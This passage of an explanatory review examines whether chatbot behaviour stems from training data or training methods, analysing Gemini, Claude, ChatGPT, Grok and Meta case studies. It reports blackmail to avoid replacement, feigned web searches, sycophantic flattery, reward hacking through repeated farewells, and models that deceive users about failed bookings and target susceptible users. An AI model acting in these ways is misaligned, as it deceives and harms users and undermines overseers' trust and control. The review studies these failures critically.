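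None of these factors isolates data or algorithms. The researchers estimated computation as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, so the quantity of text counts as computation. The developer's effect includes the quality of the text, the teacher models and the training methods. By this measure, Microsoft's models used computation about 60 times as efficiently as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's about twice as efficiently. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on synthetic text, so its lead could come from data, method or both. Efficiency also varied about 41-fold among models from the same developer, even with the highest and lowest tenths excluded.

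### Why different companies' models give similar answers

Unlike the two comparisons above, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) covers open-ended requests, which have no correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave more than 70 models 100 such requests, drawn from real conversations, and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They compared the answers using embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. The figure for China's DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o was 0.81, and both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in advertisements for phone cases.

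Two answers to the same request share a subject, so the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, 0.1 to 0.2, is a weak baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. Their median similarity was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8, which Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Some convergence still seems to remain, since pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, but time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried.

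People may also give similar answers to the same question, so the similarity between models needs a human comparison. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.75 between different models' answers and about 0.66 between different people's. In Basque, however, people's answers were more similar than the models'. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that answers from two different models are nearly as close in meaning as two answers from the same model, but differ much more in wording and in their use of emphasis such as bold type.

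Models make similar mistakes as well. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In a larger collection of 349 models, sharing a maker raised this rate by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models chose the same wrong option more often, even when they had different makers and architectures.

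Random choice is another weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people who make mistakes would probably cluster on them too. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the link with accuracy, because two good models that both gave the true answer would count as making the same error.

#### Shared text, copied outputs or similar methods

*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) lists several likely causes of the similarity, including overlapping web text, the transformer architecture, next-token prediction and similar post-training. Jiang and colleagues also suggest contamination by synthetic data as a cause. Comparing finished models can hardly distinguish these causes, because most of the models share all of them.

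The best evidence for shared web text comes from an experiment. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) fine-tuned a Llama base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five subjects they planned to test. The model then favoured one comparison for each of four subjects, although none of these comparisons had appeared in the examples. When they added a single metaphor that used the favoured comparison for a subject, that comparison's share of answers rose to between 48% and 92%. A metaphor comparing time to a sandwich had no such effect until they included five to seven copies.

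Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify a preference learned in pretraining but cannot introduce one. The repeated sandwiches show that SFT can introduce one, given enough examples. Their other main result, that answers from the same model are already very similar after SFT, is also weaker than it looks. Most of the similarities were above 0.7, but Schaeffer and colleagues found about as much similarity between answers with different ideas, using the same embedding method and many of the same requests.

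Still, the metaphor experiment makes it likely that many of the ideas that models use most often come from pretraining. It does not show how those ideas got into the corpus. Recent web crawls probably contain a good deal of text written by chatbots, so training on shared web text partly means training on other models' outputs. The differences in wording are some evidence against direct copying as the main cause, though a student model could learn a teacher's ideas without its phrasing.

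Similar post-training methods can make models more alike without supplying any ideas. Suppose two companies' base models each compare time to a river in 60% of answers and divide the rest equally among the same four alternatives. Their answers then match 40% of the time. If both companies' post-training raises the river's share to 90%, the answers match 81% of the time. In this example, the models share the river comparison because of their corpora, and post-training makes it more frequent. The dispute over why post-training reduces variety within one model therefore also bears on why different models resemble each other.

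### Political differences between makers and languages

Models that use the same metaphors can still express different political views. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. They used prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden" because a direct question about opinions might get an unnatural answer. In a new conversation, the same model rated how favourable its description was. The researchers then averaged the ratings for figures associated with each of 61 positions, such as support for the European Union.

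Both the language and the maker's region made a difference. Chinese models prompted in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet and Chinese leaders, and less favourable to opposition politicians in Hong Kong, than American models prompted in English. That comparison varies both language and maker, but models from different makers also differed when prompted in the same language. In English, Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to figures associated with progressive values. In Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable than other Chinese models to figures associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's model favoured those associated with central planning.

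The language of the question cannot explain the difference between Gemini and Grok, so it must come from something the companies did differently. That could equally be their selection of pretraining text or their post-training. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the cause. Because each model rated its own descriptions, some of the differences may also come from the rating.

#### Before and after post-training

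A comparison of base models with their finished versions can separate the two stages. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, did this for seven pairs of models from seven companies. They described clashes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and asked which had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and the order of their names. The score is the log-odds of siding with China, so zero is neutral and a positive number favours China. These are the results in English for the four Chinese companies' models:

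| Model | Base | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 |

The models from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral moved away from China by between 0.72 and 2.04. Six of the seven models moved in the direction expected from the maker's country. If each direction were a coin toss, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight.

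Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China, but when it had to explain its reasoning before choosing, it picked China only about as often as the other country. Its probabilities still leaned slightly towards China. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the base models may also have had preferences that a forced choice did not bring out.

The paper's title overstates the evidence. The comparison separates two stages of training but does not separate data from algorithm, because the example answers and ratings used in post-training are also data. It also cannot show whether a company intended the shift or caused it while training for something else, such as helpfulness.

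#### State media in the training text

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched CulturaX, a public corpus drawn from web crawls, for long passages that also appear in articles the Chinese state had scripted or distributed through an official app. They found such passages in 1.64% of the Chinese documents, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of this material in the corpus. State media's share may be larger in languages with less text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media make up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

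Waight and colleagues measured the effect of such text by giving Llama 2 additional pretraining on different sets of Chinese documents, followed by standard post-training in English. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. Other state-controlled news on similar topics and ordinary Chinese web text shifted the answers in the same direction, but less strongly. Because the researchers changed the documents and kept the method the same, this is an effect of data. The experiment shows that state media can influence one small model, but it does not measure how much state media has influenced commercial models, whose makers use other corpora and more post-training.

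For commercial models, the researchers had to rely on differences between languages. People who did not know which language the answers were originally in judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answers more favourable to China than its English ones in 75.3% of pairs, compared with about 50% for questions unrelated to China. They then tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The less press freedom a country had, the more the models' answers tended to favour its government in its own language compared with English. The researchers have since obtained similar results with newer models.

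American companies have no obvious reason to make their chatbots praise foreign governments in those governments' own languages, so the training text is the more likely cause. But a difference between languages alone does not prove this. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), six of eight models that answered sensitive questions about China factually in English refused or steered the answer in Chinese. One of them, GLM-Z1, gave detailed answers about the Tiananmen protests in English but refused in Chinese. A change this abrupt looks more like a result of post-training than of the balance of opinion in web text.

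Bladon and Bent's tests of seven base models provide some further evidence for the role of pretraining. All seven were more favourable to China in Chinese than in English, by about 0.3 on average, and post-training did not reliably enlarge this gap. Some of the gap may come from the translations, which imitated the style of China's state news agency. But in this test, the gap was already present before post-training, whereas Qwen's strong preference for China in English appeared only afterwards.

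Some differences between chatbots may not come from training. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with a version hosted by Amazon's cloud service. On topics sensitive in China, DeepSeek-R1's answers differed markedly from those of a mostly Western group of models, but the Amazon version's did not. On American politics, the two versions were nearly indistinguishable. If both used the same weights, the cause must be something added in deployment, such as a hidden instruction or a filter.

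## Investigations of deployed chatbots

A company that makes a chatbot knows which example answers and reward signals went into it, and can retrain the model with one of them changed. Few published investigations do this, because retraining is expensive and the company mainly wants the unwanted behaviour to stop. Companies also choose which cases to make public, so outsiders can't tell whether those cases are typical. ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed at least six incidents of unwanted behaviour and promised to track it more closely.

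### Gemini with only supervised fine-tuning

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, published in June 2026, comes closest to a controlled experiment on commercial models. The company's interpretability researchers took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and gave them supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on Gemini's own mixture of examples, but no reinforcement learning (RL). They then compared these models with the production versions, which had gone through all of post-training.

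The researchers gave the models ethical dilemmas, and another model judged how often they chose wrongly and how often they seemed to recognise a test. The researchers also counted unsafe answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones. In a programming task, the models had to speed up a program against a timer they could not edit, and a judge looked for cheating. The researchers also ran the models on 50,000 prompts from users of Google's AI Studio and had judges search the answers for unwanted behaviour.

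The models with only SFT scored much like the production models throughout, which the researchers had not expected. They conclude that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour. They do not extend this conclusion to other companies' models, and they say it may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

This comparison measures what the later stages added to a model that had already been through SFT. It does not separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining, although the title credits SFT. One reader asked how the models had scored before SFT, but the researchers give no figures. Similar scores can also hide differences. The researchers think many of the flags in the AI Studio test were false alarms. If a judge wrongly flagged 2% of each model's answers, true rates of 0.1% and 0.3% would appear as roughly 2.1% and 2.3%, and a threefold difference would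 be easy to miss.

Another reader suggested that Google may simply be bad at using RL for safety, in which case the result applies to Google's recipe rather than to RL in general. RL can change this kind of behaviour. Wang and colleagues made o3-mini misaligned by rewarding bad answers. OpenAI has also reported that, as RL for capabilities continued, o3 and later models reasoned more about how a task was rewarded, graded or supervised.

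### Swapping the teacher's answers

If SFT is responsible for an unwanted trait, the obvious remedy is to delete the examples that display it. Google DeepMind found that this often works badly, and its researchers looked for the reason in a second post from June 2026, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* They studied three traits of Gemini:

- Date confusion is doubt that the year is really 2026. The researchers asked for summaries of documents dated 2026 and counted how often the model expressed such doubt.
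- Blackmail is a tendency to threaten someone in a contrived scenario that offers the opportunity.
- Negative emotion is the distress a model expresses when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. A judge scored its intensity from 0 to 10.

Their method requires SFT data from a second developer that does not produce the traits, and they used the data of Olmo 3, an openly documented model. Gemini and Olmo differ in their base models, SFT prompts and SFT answers, so comparing the finished models would not show which of the three matters. The researchers therefore kept the Gemini 3 Flash base model, took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's data and changed only the answers. One version used Olmo's original answers, generated by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The others used new answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

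The student model acquired date confusion and a tendency to blackmail when trained on Gemini's answers, but not when trained on Olmo's answers to the same prompts. Students trained on Kimi's and GLM's answers also tended to score high or low as their teachers did. These traits are therefore neither an inevitable result of Gemini's pretraining nor a product of the SFT prompts alone.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers replaced Gemini's prompts with Olmo's, and it hardly depended on which model had written the answers. The base model also seems to contribute, because Gemini's base model showed more negative emotion than Olmo's after both were trained on the same Olmo data. Therefore, no single account of where Gemini's personality comes from fits all three traits.

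The researchers doubt that subliminal learning explains the transfer, because Gemini 3 Flash and its teacher started from different weights. This difference makes the explanation less likely but does not rule it out, since Tang and colleagues found some transfer even between models with different starting weights. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also reports that transfer across models is much weaker but not absent. A better reason for doubt is that the answers that mattered for date confusion were about dates, whereas subliminal learning works through unrelated material.

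#### Replacement and deletion

To find out which answers carried a trait, the researchers mixed the two sources. They first chose at random which prompts would get Gemini's answers and which would get Olmo's. If a trait simply grew in proportion to the share $s$ of Gemini answers, its rate would be

$$B(s) = (1-s)\,B_{\text{Olmo}} + s\,B_{\text{Gemini}}$$

where $B_{\text{Olmo}}$ and $B_{\text{Gemini}}$ are the rates after training on answers from one source only. Date confusion stayed close to this line. Blackmail rose faster, so a small share of Gemini answers was enough, although the results were noisier.

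They then selected prompts by content. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, the answer from Gemini or Olmo mentioned a date. If every answer counted equally, these would supply about 7% of the effect. The results for date confusion, slightly simplified, were:

| Answers to the 734 prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Present |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Absent |
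| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | Present |
| None (prompts deleted) | Olmo's | Absent |

Blackmail followed the same pattern for 540 prompts where one of the answers involved roleplay. Replacing Gemini's answers to about 5% of the prompts removed the tendency to blackmail, while deleting those prompts hardly changed it.

These sets of prompts are not necessary in the ordinary sense, although the researchers call them "sufficient and necessary", because the trait remains when they are deleted. The table suggests that Olmo's answers about dates teach the student to accept the date. When the prompts are missing, the student does not learn this and extends whatever it has learned from Gemini's other answers. The 734 answers therefore have a large effect compared with Olmo's answers, but almost none compared with no answers. This fits Northcott's definition of a cause's strength, which requires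 a named alternative.

It also shows a weakness of methods that estimate what would happen if a few examples were missing, as influence functions in effect do. If several parts of a dataset can each teach a trait, removing any one of them leaves the trait unchanged, so each appears to have no influence.

How the trait spreads from the remaining answers is still unclear. These answers may contain milder versions of the trait that a filter misses, or suggest a persona that the student adopts as a whole. For blackmail, the researchers favour a more specific explanation, that Gemini tends to role-play and the student learns to do the same. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that nearly every set of Gemini answers they tried affected blackmail. One set used 89 prompts from a collection of safety-related requests, chosen because Gemini or Olmo had refused to answer them.

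The researchers apparently trained only one model per mixture. They also did not do the swaps on Gemini's own SFT prompts, so they have not identified the examples that cause the traits in the real product. Olmo 3 is an imperfect comparison for blackmail because it almost never noticed the opportunity. But the Gemini model trained on Olmo's answers noticed it only slightly less often than the others did and was still the least likely to take it, so its good conduct was not just a failure to understand the scenario.

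#### What a teacher passes on

The results change how to interpret the finding that RL adds little to Gemini's safety scores, because the teacher in the swaps, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is a production model that has itself been through RL. If RL gives a teacher a trait, SFT on the teacher's answers can pass it to a student that has had no RL. Shenfeld and colleagues saw this with skills, when SFT on an RL-trained model's answers reproduced most of what that model had learned through RL. The Gemini researchers conclude that once a developer has one model with a desired behaviour, later models can acquire it more easily.

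The experiments did not test whether RL was the original source of date confusion or blackmail. That would require comparing answers from the same teacher before and after its own RL. In the first experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar safety scores with and without RL, which gives some reason to look for an earlier source. If RL created one of these traits, it may have done so in an earlier model whose answers were included in the SFT data.

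Some of the date confusion may have a more ordinary cause, which is pretraining text that ends before 2026. A reader commenting on Google DeepMind's post described a quick test in which two of Google's open Gemma models expressed doubt about the date, but not much more than a Qwen model did.

### Claude and the missing safety examples

Anthropic investigated the same kind of blackmail in its Claude 4 models and reached a different explanation. In the fictional scenario, a model learns that the company it works for plans to replace it and finds evidence of an affair in an engineer's emails. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three possible causes. Training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other skills might have generalized badly, or safety training might not have covered such situations,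 leaving the model to behave as it had learned to in pretraining.

The researchers attribute the model's misbehaviour mainly to a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, with no examples in which the model used tools such as an email account. They think the model treated the unfamiliar scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction often does. In a related scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude. This supports their idea that safety training had taught the model to associate good conduct with the Claude character more than with AI systems in general.

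Several experiments changed the training data but kept the same test. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the harmful action in 22% of cases, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 similar scenarios where the assistant behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. The researchers then added an instruction about ethics or openness when generating new answers, and removed it before training. These answers explained the reasons for behaving well more fully, and training on the best version lowered the rate to about 3%.

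Three million tokens of Claude's advice to users facing ethical dilemmas matched the result of about 85 million tokens of scenarios, even though the advice looked quite unlike the test. The quality of the answers again accounted for most of the effect. The harmful action returned in 19% of cases when the researchers omitted the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow its constitution, Anthropic's document about how Claude should behave.

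In other experiments, they trained a base model on machine-written documents before SFT. A large set of documents about the constitution, combined with stories about admirable AI systems, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories did not have to mention blackmail. This agrees with what Tice and colleagues found in much smaller models, where the effects of stories about AI weakened during post-training but persisted.

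These experiments are good evidence about remedies, but they do not establish the original cause, because better examples could have reduced blackmail whichever of the three explanations was right. Kutasov and colleagues also point out that the models kept improving during RL, which they take as evidence that Anthropic's usual training was not to blame. But this RL used only tasks designed to make models harmless, so the improvement is some evidence about whether safety training accidentally rewarded blackmail, and very little evidence about RL on programming and other skills.

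The Gemini swaps give another reason to doubt that missing examples always make a model fall back on science fiction. Olmo's SFT prompts were presumably not chosen to cover blackmail by AI agents, yet a Gemini base model trained on Olmo's answers seldom blackmailed anyone. However, Gemini and Claude have different base models, and a gap in the training examples might be harmless in one and harmful in the other. Both investigations found that changing the answers to the same prompts had a large effect, and that finding is more secure than either company's account of the cause.

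Kutasov and colleagues mostly used SFT because it was quicker, but they report that the same prompts had similar effects in RL when the rewards favoured the right conduct. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations also improved their RL results, even though the user's request stayed the same and the tools did not help with it. Both results suggest that the range of situations in training mattered more here than the choice between SFT and RL.

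### ChatGPT's goblins

OpenAI has described a case in which the route from a reward to later training data can be traced. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly familiar in conversation. The company checked for verbal habits and found that "goblin" had become 175% more common and "gremlin" 52% more common. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) attributes most of the increase to a setting that let users choose a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot.

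The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Goblins were therefore mentioned about 78 times as often per response with the setting as without it. This difference alone does not show that training was the cause, because the Nerdy system prompt called for playful language, which might well have increased mentions of goblins.

OpenAI ran two further checks on training. First, it compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin", using the scores from the reward for the Nerdy personality. In 76.2% of the datasets, answers with either word scored higher on average. Second, it tracked how often the words appeared during training. As they became more common with the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it, although the reward applied only with the prompt. For example, if the share of answers with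 "goblin" had tripled from 1% to 3% with the Nerdy prompt, it might have tripled from 0.01% to 0.03% without it.

OpenAI explains the spread as a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain an unusual word.
3. The word becomes more common in the model's rollouts.
4. Developers use some of those rollouts as SFT examples.
5. The model trained on these examples uses the word even more readily.

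A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Someone who examined only GPT-5.5 could reasonably blame its SFT data, while someone with the records of the earlier models would blame a reward, and each would be partly right. The Gemini experiments made this kind of inheritance from earlier models plausible but could not trace it to RL.

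The reward audit is strong evidence that training favoured these words, but the 76.2% should be compared with a baseline of about 50%. If mentioning goblins did not affect the reward, about half of the datasets would still show a small advantage for them by chance. OpenAI did not report training a model without the Nerdy reward, so it is unknown how much of the increase that reward caused. GPT-5.5 does not cleanly isolate the effect of the SFT data either, because its training began before OpenAI had found the cause, and the old reward may also have affected it.

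After OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. This shows the influence of the prompt, because the model did not need retraining. For later training, OpenAI removed the reward and filtered out examples with creature words. In the meantime, it instructed GPT-5.5 to avoid goblins in Codex, its programming tool. The Gemini result gives some reason to doubt that filtering alone would have worked, but a single word is much easier to filter out than a tendency such as date confusion. OpenAI reported no figures for a model trained after both changes, and such figures would not separate the effect of filtering from that of removing the reward.

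Another faulty reward had more serious results. According to an OpenAI passage reposted by Jayjader, a user of the discussion site Lemmy, a bug in GPT-5.1's training rewarded superficial use of the web browser, and the model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. This habit made up most of the model's deceptive behaviour after its public release.

### GPT-4o's flattery

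On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first explained the problem by saying it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. On 2 May 2025 it published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had combined several changes, including some involving user feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal,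 which had kept flattery in check.

OpenAI has not published its scoring formula, but a weighted sum shows how this could happen:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2$$

Here $r_1$ is the main reward, $r_2$ is the reward from user feedback, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ are their weights. With invented scores for two answers to a user's poor business plan, the totals might be:

| Answer | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | Total, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Total, weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
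|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

With the same ratings, the frank answer wins under the first pair of weights and the flattering answer wins under the second. If users had liked both answers equally, the frank one would have won under either pair. The flattery therefore results from both the users' taste, which is in the data, and the weights, which are settings of the algorithm.

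The programmer and blogger Simon Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the thumbs data in this way for the first time. He noted that the company had been collecting it for a couple of years. OpenAI's first account mentions such feedback as part of its normal methods, so the separate reward signal may have been new, rather than the data.

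Willison also suspected that ChatGPT's memory, which brings material from earlier conversations into new ones, contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Memory could have this effect without any retraining, because it gives the chatbot more of the user's hopes and opinions to agree with.

The rollback is good evidence that something in the update was responsible, since the same public was using the same product a few days earlier and later. It does not show which change was responsible, because it reversed all of them at once. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment and did not report any runs that omitted one change at a time. Testing every combination of even the three changes it named would require eight models.

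OpenAI's usual way of preparing updates makes such a problem hard to foresee. The company tests many small adjustments separately and then combines the promising ones. Each change in this update had looked beneficial on its own, but separate tests cannot show how changes interact. The combined model did well in the company's automatic tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and in a trial with a small number of users. The trial was a poor safeguard because its measures included the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped to train the model. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

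### Tay and XiaoIce

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot for people aged 18 to 24 that learned from its users. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, it began to post offensive tweets, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. The company said trolls had attacked Tay by exploiting the way it based its replies on its interactions with people.

When Microsoft released Tay, it already had a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, which had been running in China since late 2014, apparently without a major incident. In its apology for Tay, which the AI Incident Database preserves, the company wrote that 40 million people were using XiaoIce and that its success had led Microsoft to wonder how such a chatbot would do in a very different culture. The two releases can look like an experiment in which Microsoft kept the program and changed the users.

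Comparing Tay with XiaoIce cannot separate the effect of training data from that of the learning algorithm, because too much else differed. The chatbots used different languages and social networks, and outside reports described Tay only as similar to XiaoIce or based on it. XiaoIce's makers had also had more than a year to find and correct its faults. Fortune (2016) pointed out that XiaoIce learned from a heavily censored web, where the authorities would probably have stopped trolls who tried to provoke it. Censorship could thus have protected XiaoIce both by cleaning the text it learned from and by discouraging attacks. Peter Bright of Ars Technica, whom Santa Clara University quotes, also emphasised the difference in environment, but left the explanation to researchers.

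It is unclear how much Tay's weights changed as it talked to users. According to an earlier report in Fortune (2016), Microsoft had trained Tay on anonymised public data, and Tay would get smarter as people talked to it and record conversations to adapt its speech to each person. An offensive reply could therefore have come from changed weights, stored notes or the words a user had just typed. To separate these causes, Microsoft would have had to send the same hostile messages to a copy of Tay that could not learn. It would also have had to run identical copies of Tay with different groups of users to measure the users' effect.

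### Grok's change of instructions

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI, Grok's behaviour changed abruptly without any retraining. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company's statement that an update on the evening of 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions, which affected how Grok interpreted users' posts and remained active for 16 hours.

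Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reports that Grok's instructions included "You tell it like it is". Grok also drew on existing posts by X users, some of which contained extremist views. Both the instructions and the posts reached the model through its prompt, not as training data. xAI removed the old code and said it would publish the new system prompt.

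The timing supports xAI's account, because the change began with an update to the surrounding software and new weights are not needed to explain it. The end of the episode is less informative, because xAI froze Grok's account on X, which would have stopped the public posts whatever their cause. A direct test would give the same model the same posts with and without each of the old instructions. xAI named the instructions it held responsible but published no figures from such a test.

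Musk offered other explanations the same week. On 9 July he said Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts. On 12 July, in a post that Maginative reproduces, he wrote that he had spent hours trying to find a system prompt that avoided both "woke" answers and "mechahitler", but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He thus blamed pretraining and promised that a new base model would do better.

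The explanations are compatible. According to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model". That is true of the change that set off the episode, but the model's training still determined how it responded to the instructions. A model with different training might have criticised the same extremist posts, even when instructed "You tell it like it is". Giving the old instructions to several companies' models would show how much of the behaviour was specific to Grok.

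## Studies of models trained on user reactions and on their own output

A chatbot's answers can influence the training of its successors. The company can turn people's reactions to the answers into a reward signal. People also post the answers online, where later web crawls collect them as training text. Through both feedback loops, an effect of the algorithm can return as data, as happened with ChatGPT's goblins.

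### Hearts as a reward signal

Users of Meta's chatbot can mark an answer with a heart, and they do so for about one answer in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would receive one. They then trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights for helpfulness, safety and hearts at once. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test, Meta assigned users at random to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts:

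| Weight for hearts | Change in hearts | Answers containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The 28% gain is about 280 more hearts per million answers. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain is about 1% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

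The farewells arose because users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had not finished. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition at a weight of 0.1, and no visible reward hacking (raising the score without improving the answer). But that version still said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline. It produced about a third of the highest-weight version's gain in hearts and more than 60% of its rise in farewells. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

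All three versions used the same user reactions and the same reward model, so the differences among them come from the weight, a setting of the algorithm. But the weight mattered only because of what users liked, as in the example of GPT-4o's flattery. To measure the users' contribution, Meta could have removed the hearts on farewells, trained a new reward model and repeated the runs. The experiment covers only one round of feedback, because Meta did not report retraining on reactions to the new versions.

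### Susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeated the cycle of collecting ratings and training on them several times, but with simulated users. A language model played the users and rated the answers they got from a small Llama model. The researchers then trained the Llama model on the good and bad ratings with KTO, one of the methods in Li's comparison. In one scenario, users told a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage the harmful urges and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

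The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, so that the other 98% gave good ratings to sound advice. The model learned to encourage the 2% and still gave everyone else sound advice. A small group is enough because the model can treat its members differently. Suppose encouragement scores 1 point with a susceptible user and −1 with anyone else, while sound advice scores 0. A model that encouraged everybody would average −0.96, but one that encouraged only the susceptible users would average +0.02, slightly more than if it gave everyone sound advice. Targeting scores higher however small the group is, provided the model can recognise its members. The size of the group determines how many people the model harms.

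Williams and colleagues argue that the root cause is imperfect feedback, not the training method, and a different method gave similar results in early trials. Unlike Han and colleagues, they did not vary the strength of optimization, so their experiment can't show how weak optimization would have to be to prevent targeting.

Changing the data helped less than the researchers expected. The harmful behaviour remained even when standard safety examples made up 75% of the training data. When GPT-4o-mini removed harmful conversations before each training round, the model in the booking scenario stopped lying about failed bookings but began to talk users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. The harmful models' scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity often did not change.

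The users' ratings were artificial, and a trial with real people would raise ethical problems. OpenAI's later trouble with GPT-4o's flattery showed that a reward based on real users' ratings can contribute to harmful behaviour, but it did not show that the model singled out susceptible people. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that a single user's prompts and votes can change a model's behaviour for everyone. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reward models learn to score answers higher when they mirror the user's views, and that larger models flatter more because they infer those views better. If so, a more capable model trained with the same ratings and algorithm could find susceptible users from fainter clues.

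### Model collapse

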